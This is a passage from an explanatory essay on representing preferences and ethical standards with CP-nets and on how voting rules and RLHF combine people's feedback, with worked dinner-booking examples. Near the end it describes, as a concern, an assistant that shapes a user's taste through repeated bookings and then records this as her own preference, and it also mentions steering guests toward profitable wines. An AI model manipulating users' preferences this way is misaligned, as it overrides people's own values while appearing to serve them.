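An equilibrium can be worse for every agent than another outcome. In the earlier example, rank voting selected 111 although all three agents preferred 000. Agent 1 wants B to match A, agent 2 wants C to match B, and agent 3 wants A to match C. If agent 1 controls B, agent 2 controls C and agent 3 controls A, then 111 is an equilibrium, because each agent's feature already has the value that agent wants. The outcome 000 is also an equilibrium, but no agent can move the group from 111 to 000 alone.

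This can't happen if the profile is O-legal. Suppose every agent's network ranked some outcome y above the equilibrium x. As in the argument about sequential voting, every agent would then prefer y's value on the first feature where x and y differ. The agent who controls that feature could improve x with a single flip, so x would not be an equilibrium.

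## What does this offer an AI system that serves several people?

An AI assistant that books dinner for a group has the same problem as the host. It may also have to follow a standard that none of the guests chose, such as a law, a doctor's advice or an employer's policy. A small group of researchers has proposed writing such standards as CP-nets too, so that a program can compare them with what people want.

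### Checking preferences against a standard

Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018), in *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making*, start from the view that ethical principles should override preferences when the two conflict. Ethical principles rank possible decisions, as preferences do, so a CP-net can represent either. The distance between the two CP-nets then measures how far a person's preferences depart from the principles. Their example is a hiring committee, whose preferences an organisation would check against laws and diversity guidelines.

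Rossi and Mattei (2018), in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, describe the procedure:

1. Write one CP-net for the person's preferences and another for the standard.
2. Set two thresholds, one for the distance between the networks and one for the distance between decisions.
3. Measure the distance between the networks. If it is within the first threshold, the person's favourite outcome stands.
4. Otherwise, go down the person's order from the top and stop at the first outcome that is within the second threshold of what the standard recommends.

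Rossi and Mattei leave the values of both thresholds open. Suppose Alice's employer pays for dinner and, under its sustainability policy, prefers fish to meat and local white wine to imported red. The employer's best dinner is fw and its worst is mr, Alice's favourite. Alice and her employer order four of the six pairs of dinners in opposite ways, and only Alice ranks mw against fr, so their scaled distance is 0.75. With a first threshold of 0.5, the assistant goes on to step 4.

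Suppose the second distance is the number of features on which a dinner differs from fw, and the threshold is 1. Alice's first choice, mr, differs on both features, but her second, mw, differs only in the main dish, so she gets meat with white wine. A threshold of 0 would give her fw, while a threshold of 2 would give her mr, the worst dinner under the policy.

The first test seems to do more harm than good. If a person's favourite is acceptable under the second threshold, step 4 selects it immediately, however far apart the networks are. The first test therefore changes the result only when it accepts a favourite that the second would have rejected. Similar networks are also poor evidence that a favourite is acceptable, because when the networks have no arrows, a disagreement on any one binary feature produces the same distance. A committee that follows the guidelines on everything except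 sex discrimination is then as close to them as one that differs only on the length of the interview. Counting features in the second test has the same weakness unless some features are compulsory.

*Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* reports experiments in which following the principles did not significantly reduce the quality of decisions, as judged by people's own preferences. The size of any reduction must depend on the thresholds, however, because a loose threshold leaves Alice's decision unchanged.

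### Who writes the standard?

Rossi and Loreggia (2019), in *Preferences and Ethical Priorities*, point out that representing preferences and principles separately lets different parties supply each. Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, in *Modeling and Reasoning with Preferences and Ethical Priorities in AI Systems*, want AI systems to follow the constraints and principles that a human would follow. But people disagree about these. In a survey on kidney exchanges that George and Ozaki cite, the 289 participants did not agree on which patients should have priority. Rossi and Mattei add that standards vary between cultures and change over time, and they want consumer groups, civil society and policy makers to have a say.

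If those groups disagree, writing the standard is itself a problem of combining preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about "constitutions", the written principles that developers use to train some language models.

CP-nets suit some standards well. A conditional row can state what to do once someone has broken another rule, as in "serve fish, but if you serve meat, at least choose the local wine". *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) applies the formalism to such norms. Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017), in *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, also like that CP-nets need no numbers, which people may find even harder to give for ethical principles than for tastes. However, they note that some orderings do not fit a CP-net, so the network may only approximate the true standard, and that comparing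 two options can take too long for a machine that has to choose quickly between two catastrophic ones.

A standard could also come from people's judgments about particular cases. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, asked people recruited online when someone may cut in line. Each participant judged scenarios set in one of three places: a deli (12 scenarios), a bathroom (7) or an airport security check (6). The scenarios varied, among other things, how long the person would delay the line and how much they would gain by cutting.

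Awad and colleagues modelled the answers with a SEP-net, an extension of CP-nets with three layers. Scenario features describe the situation. Evaluation features record judgments about it, such as the benefit to the people waiting. Preference features can depend on both. The best version predicted 78.7 percent of the answers in the test data, equalling XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method. It trained in 22 milliseconds, compared with 109 for XGBoost.

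The preference table in this SEP-net contains the most frequent answer for each row, so it is a majority vote. Any answer that differs from the majority's counts as a prediction error. We therefore can't tell from the accuracy figure how many errors come from a poor model and how many from real disagreement.

In *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, Greene, Rossi and colleagues expect people and machines to make many decisions together, so a standard also has to work for groups. In a set of slides, Rossi considers both merging a moral ordering with one agent's preferences and adding shared principles to a collective decision. The two approaches can give different results. Suppose the assistant counts votes for dish and wine separately, using Alice's, Bob's and Carol's favourites, and allows one difference from the policy's favourite, fw. As before, fr wins,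 and it is acceptable because only the wine differs. If the assistant instead applies the policy to each guest's favourite before counting, Alice's choice becomes mw. White wine then has two votes, and the group gets fw.

### From a request to a decision

Suppose Alice, Carol and Dan ask the assistant to book their dinner, this time without the policy. The assistant first needs their preference tables. These have only seven rows in total because the dinner has two features, but a trip with twenty features might require each traveller to fill in 80 rows. Few people would do that, so the assistant would have to extract the rows from ordinary conversation.

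In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) say that feedback should be natural to give, informative about people's values and usable by the system. Open comments are natural and informative, while preference tables are informative and usable. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a language model could translate comments into formal data such as a partial ordering.

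*Distributed Multi-Agent Coordination Using Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Mahmud, Benhamou Goldfajn and Zilberstein, 2025) presents agents that do something similar, such as scheduling meetings for their owners. In one version, a language model turns each owner's instructions into a table of penalties for joint choices. Pairs of agents exchange their tables and revise them over several rounds. If they still disagree, they apply a simple rule, such as taking the average or maximum. A conventional algorithm then looks for the choices with the lowest total penalty. The researchers tested several types of agent on graph-colouring and meeting-scheduling problems, using models such as GPT-4o that newer ones have since surpassed.

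The drawback of this design is that the agents settle disagreements before the algorithm runs. An agreed cost of 5 may mean that both owners find a choice moderately inconvenient, or that its cost is 0 for one and 10 for the other. An assistant that kept each person's original table could still distinguish these cases. The agents also produce cost tables rather than CP-nets, so their performance wouldn't measure how accurately a language model can identify someone's features, arrows and rows.

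Another approach uses text embeddings to represent each person's comments as a point in space, then looks for a compromise near everyone's points. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) point out that standard embeddings measure similarity of meaning rather than agreement. "Red wine with fish, please" and "no red wine with fish, please" are about the same subject, but the two speakers want opposite things. Standard embeddings still carry a coarse signal about preferences, because people who agree often write similar things.

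Once the assistant has the rows, an ordinary program should compare the outcomes. Hosseini and colleagues found that language models tended to mishandle incomparable items. A program that follows the tables correctly will never report that Carol has a preference between fw and mr, because her tables don't rank one above the other.

The assistant would next check that the tables are consistent, which is easy for complete tables without cycles of arrows but can be very hard otherwise. Consistent tables may still be wrong, so the assistant could test Alice's by asking her to compare mr with fw, which she has never done directly. One row for the main dish and one for the wine together imply that she prefers mr. If she says she prefers fw, at least one of those rows is wrong or depends on something the network leaves out.

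Someone also has to choose a voting rule. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate how much this can matter with 23 voters and three options:

| Voters | Order |
|---|---|
| 4 | A ≻ B ≻ C |
| 4 | A ≻ C ≻ B |
| 9 | B ≻ C ≻ A |
| 4 | C ≻ A ≻ B |
| 2 | C ≻ B ≻ A |

The Borda rule selects C, with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. The pairwise majorities form a cycle, and ranked pairs ignores the narrowest majority and selects B. Each option therefore wins under one of the rules, and the assistant can't determine which rule to use from the voters' orders alone. For Alice, Carol and Dan, sequential majority voting seems a reasonable choice, because their profile is O-legal and the rule requires only their tables.

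The assistant books fish with white wine and can explain why in two sentences. Carol and Dan preferred fish to meat, but Alice didn't. Given fish, Alice and Dan preferred white wine, but Carol didn't. All three can check their own rows and see that if either Carol or Dan had preferred meat, the result would have been meat with red wine. *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly* raises the lack of such explanations as a concern about machine-learned ethics.

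However, explanations can conflict with privacy. Even if the assistant reveals only the vote counts, a guest who loses 2 to 1 knows how the other two voted. Votes on complete outcomes are also harder to explain, because a guest's vote may depend on a long chain of flips or on there being no such chain.

### What pooled ratings leave out

Developers of language models usually combine preferences much less openly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A reward model learns from the pooled comparisons to give each answer a score, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The standard version assumes that people's choices depend on the difference between two scores:

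P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

The method treats disagreement between people as noise in a shared opinion. If two-thirds of the comparisons between y and z favour y, the fitted difference is ln 2, or about 0.69, whether two guests always prefer y and one always prefers z, or all three lean slightly towards y and each picks it two times out of three.

Halpern and colleagues explain that this amounts to a voting rule. With unlimited data and complete freedom to set each score, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, which is how often each one wins against a randomly chosen alternative. At the best fit, a small change to an answer's score can't improve the fit, and this holds only if the model correctly predicts the answer's average win rate. The predicted win rate rises with the score, so the answers that win most often get the highest scores.

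Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol compare every pair of dinners equally often, and Carol chooses at random between mr and fw. Each dinner takes part in nine votes, three against each of the others. On average, mr and fw win 5.5 of them, mw wins 4 and fr wins 3. This ranking seems sensible, but it leaves out that Carol's favourite comes last and that Bob's choice of main dish depends on the wine. If Bob cancelled, the assistant could repeat a vote using Alice's and Carol's tables, but it couldn't remove his influence from the pooled scores.

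Borda scores also depend on which answers are in the data. Suppose B appears twice in the 23-voter example, in slightly different words, and nobody cares which version wins. If each version gets half a point from every voter against the other, B's total rises from 24 to 35.5. C gains only 10 points, one from each voter who prefers it to B, for a total of 35, so B now wins. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, so this could easily happen. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but its designer has to decide when two answers count as similar. In a CP-net, two texts with the same value for every feature are a single outcome.

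In real reward models, the scores can't vary independently, because the same parameters determine all of them. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem about models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. Under a broad class of training methods, including the standard one, a group can unanimously prefer one answer to another and the model can still score the second higher. Rank voting has the same fault. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens.

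Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much average satisfaction such methods can lose. They assume that each person assigns each answer a utility between 0 and 1, and that a parameter η measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. They measure the loss as the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the trained model achieves. Without the usual penalty for departing from the original model, the worst-case ratio for RLHF grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η².

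Part of this loss is unavoidable, because if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio better than about η/2 when η is large. A method called Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It looks for a random mix of answers instead of scoring each answer. The mix must do at least as well as any other mix when people compare an answer drawn from each. In the earlier four-agent majority cycle, one such mix gives each of the four dinners an equal chance.

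Asking each person more than one question may help more than changing the algorithm. If each person makes only one comparison, a group that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as a group split into two camps with strong opposite preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the different types of voter and how common each type is. This seems the best argument for giving each person their own CP-net, which keeps that person's statements together. Pooled ratings and PCP-nets don't record which statements came from the same person.

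Conitzer and colleagues want developers to combine preferences in a separate, visible step. In one proposal, a jury ranks the answers to each prompt, a chosen rule combines the rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. In another, a model learns to predict how people with given characteristics would rate an answer. The system then generates several answers to each prompt, simulates a vote by a representative sample of people, and returns the winning answer.

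These proposals come from a position paper that reports no experiments. A simulated vote can be only as good as the predictions behind it. When the options have clear features, CP-nets could replace the predicted ratings. The people whose votes the system simulates could then inspect and correct their own preference tables.

### Features that nobody listed

A vegetarian guest can't express her most important wish if the only main dishes in the tables are meat and fish. Whoever chooses the features and their values therefore has some control over the result, even if the vote is fair. The problem is larger for language models because a prompt has a practically unlimited number of possible answers.

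An assistant could reduce the problem by first asking what matters to each person and adding features when someone raises a new point. But a new feature can affect existing rows. If the assistant adds dessert, Carol may turn out to prefer red wine only when there is cheese. This seems manageable for bookings and schedules, where most of the features are known in advance. A short list of features is unlikely to capture what people disagree about in an essay or a piece of advice, so CP-nets seem poorly suited to those tasks.

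### Mild wishes, vital needs and rights

Suppose Alice is allergic to fish. Her row for Main is still m ≻ f, the same as if she simply liked meat better, and Carol and Dan can still outvote her.

Adding numbers to the tables is one reply, but the participants in Aydoğan and colleagues' holiday study found numbers much harder to give, and people can exaggerate them. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three people would honestly rate an answer 3, 6 and 6, for an average of 5. The first can lower the average to 4 by reporting 0. The median would prevent this, because it is 6 either way, but it also ignores how strongly the first person objects.

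Even if people report their utilities honestly, a system must still decide how to weigh one person against another. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Averaging the utilities produces a tie, but multiplying them favours the first answer. They also mention that the time people take to compare two answers can indicate how strongly they feel, so a system may be able to learn something about the strength of their preferences without asking for numbers.

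An allergy probably shouldn't be part of the vote. *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly* suggests hard constraints for ethical duties. An action is permissible if it satisfies all the constraints, and obligatory if it is the only one that does. The assistant would rule out fish before the vote, as CLA removes values that the kitchen can't serve. Alice and Carol would then outvote Dan on the wine, and the group would have meat with red wine.

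Hard constraints protect Alice better than a distance threshold, which could let agreement on other features outweigh her allergy. But the group then has to decide what counts as a right. If Dan could declare white wine a right, the others could never outvote him on it. The 2017 paper also concedes that Kant's criteria for duties look nothing like a list of forbidden combinations, and it suggests writing separate constraints for each application area.

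### People who contradict themselves or change their minds

A consistency check can find a contradiction, but it can't determine which statement the assistant should drop. Conitzer and colleagues cite a study of kidney allocation in which people became indecisive when their answers had moral consequences. They ask whether "correcting" such answers to recover someone's true values might remove useful information, and whether a developer could use corrections to discard inconvenient feedback. With CP-nets, the assistant can show people the rows that conflict and let them decide, although this takes more of their time.

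A change of mind that affects only one row is easy to record. If someone's moral views are still unsettled, *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly* suggests a PCP-net whose probabilities change as the person learns, until one order in each row has probability 1.

Changes that the assistant itself causes are harder to deal with. Kanwal and Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people form their preferences partly through interaction, especially with technology that adapts to them. An assistant that books white wine every week may gradually teach Carol to like it, and then record this as her own preference. Keeping old versions of her tables would show that her preference changed, but not whether she approves of how it changed.

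*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes aligning AI systems with standards suited to their social roles instead of with preferences. Everyone affected would negotiate these standards. A standard for dinner assistants might forbid steering guests towards the most profitable wines. It would still protect Carol even if the assistant had already changed her taste in wine.
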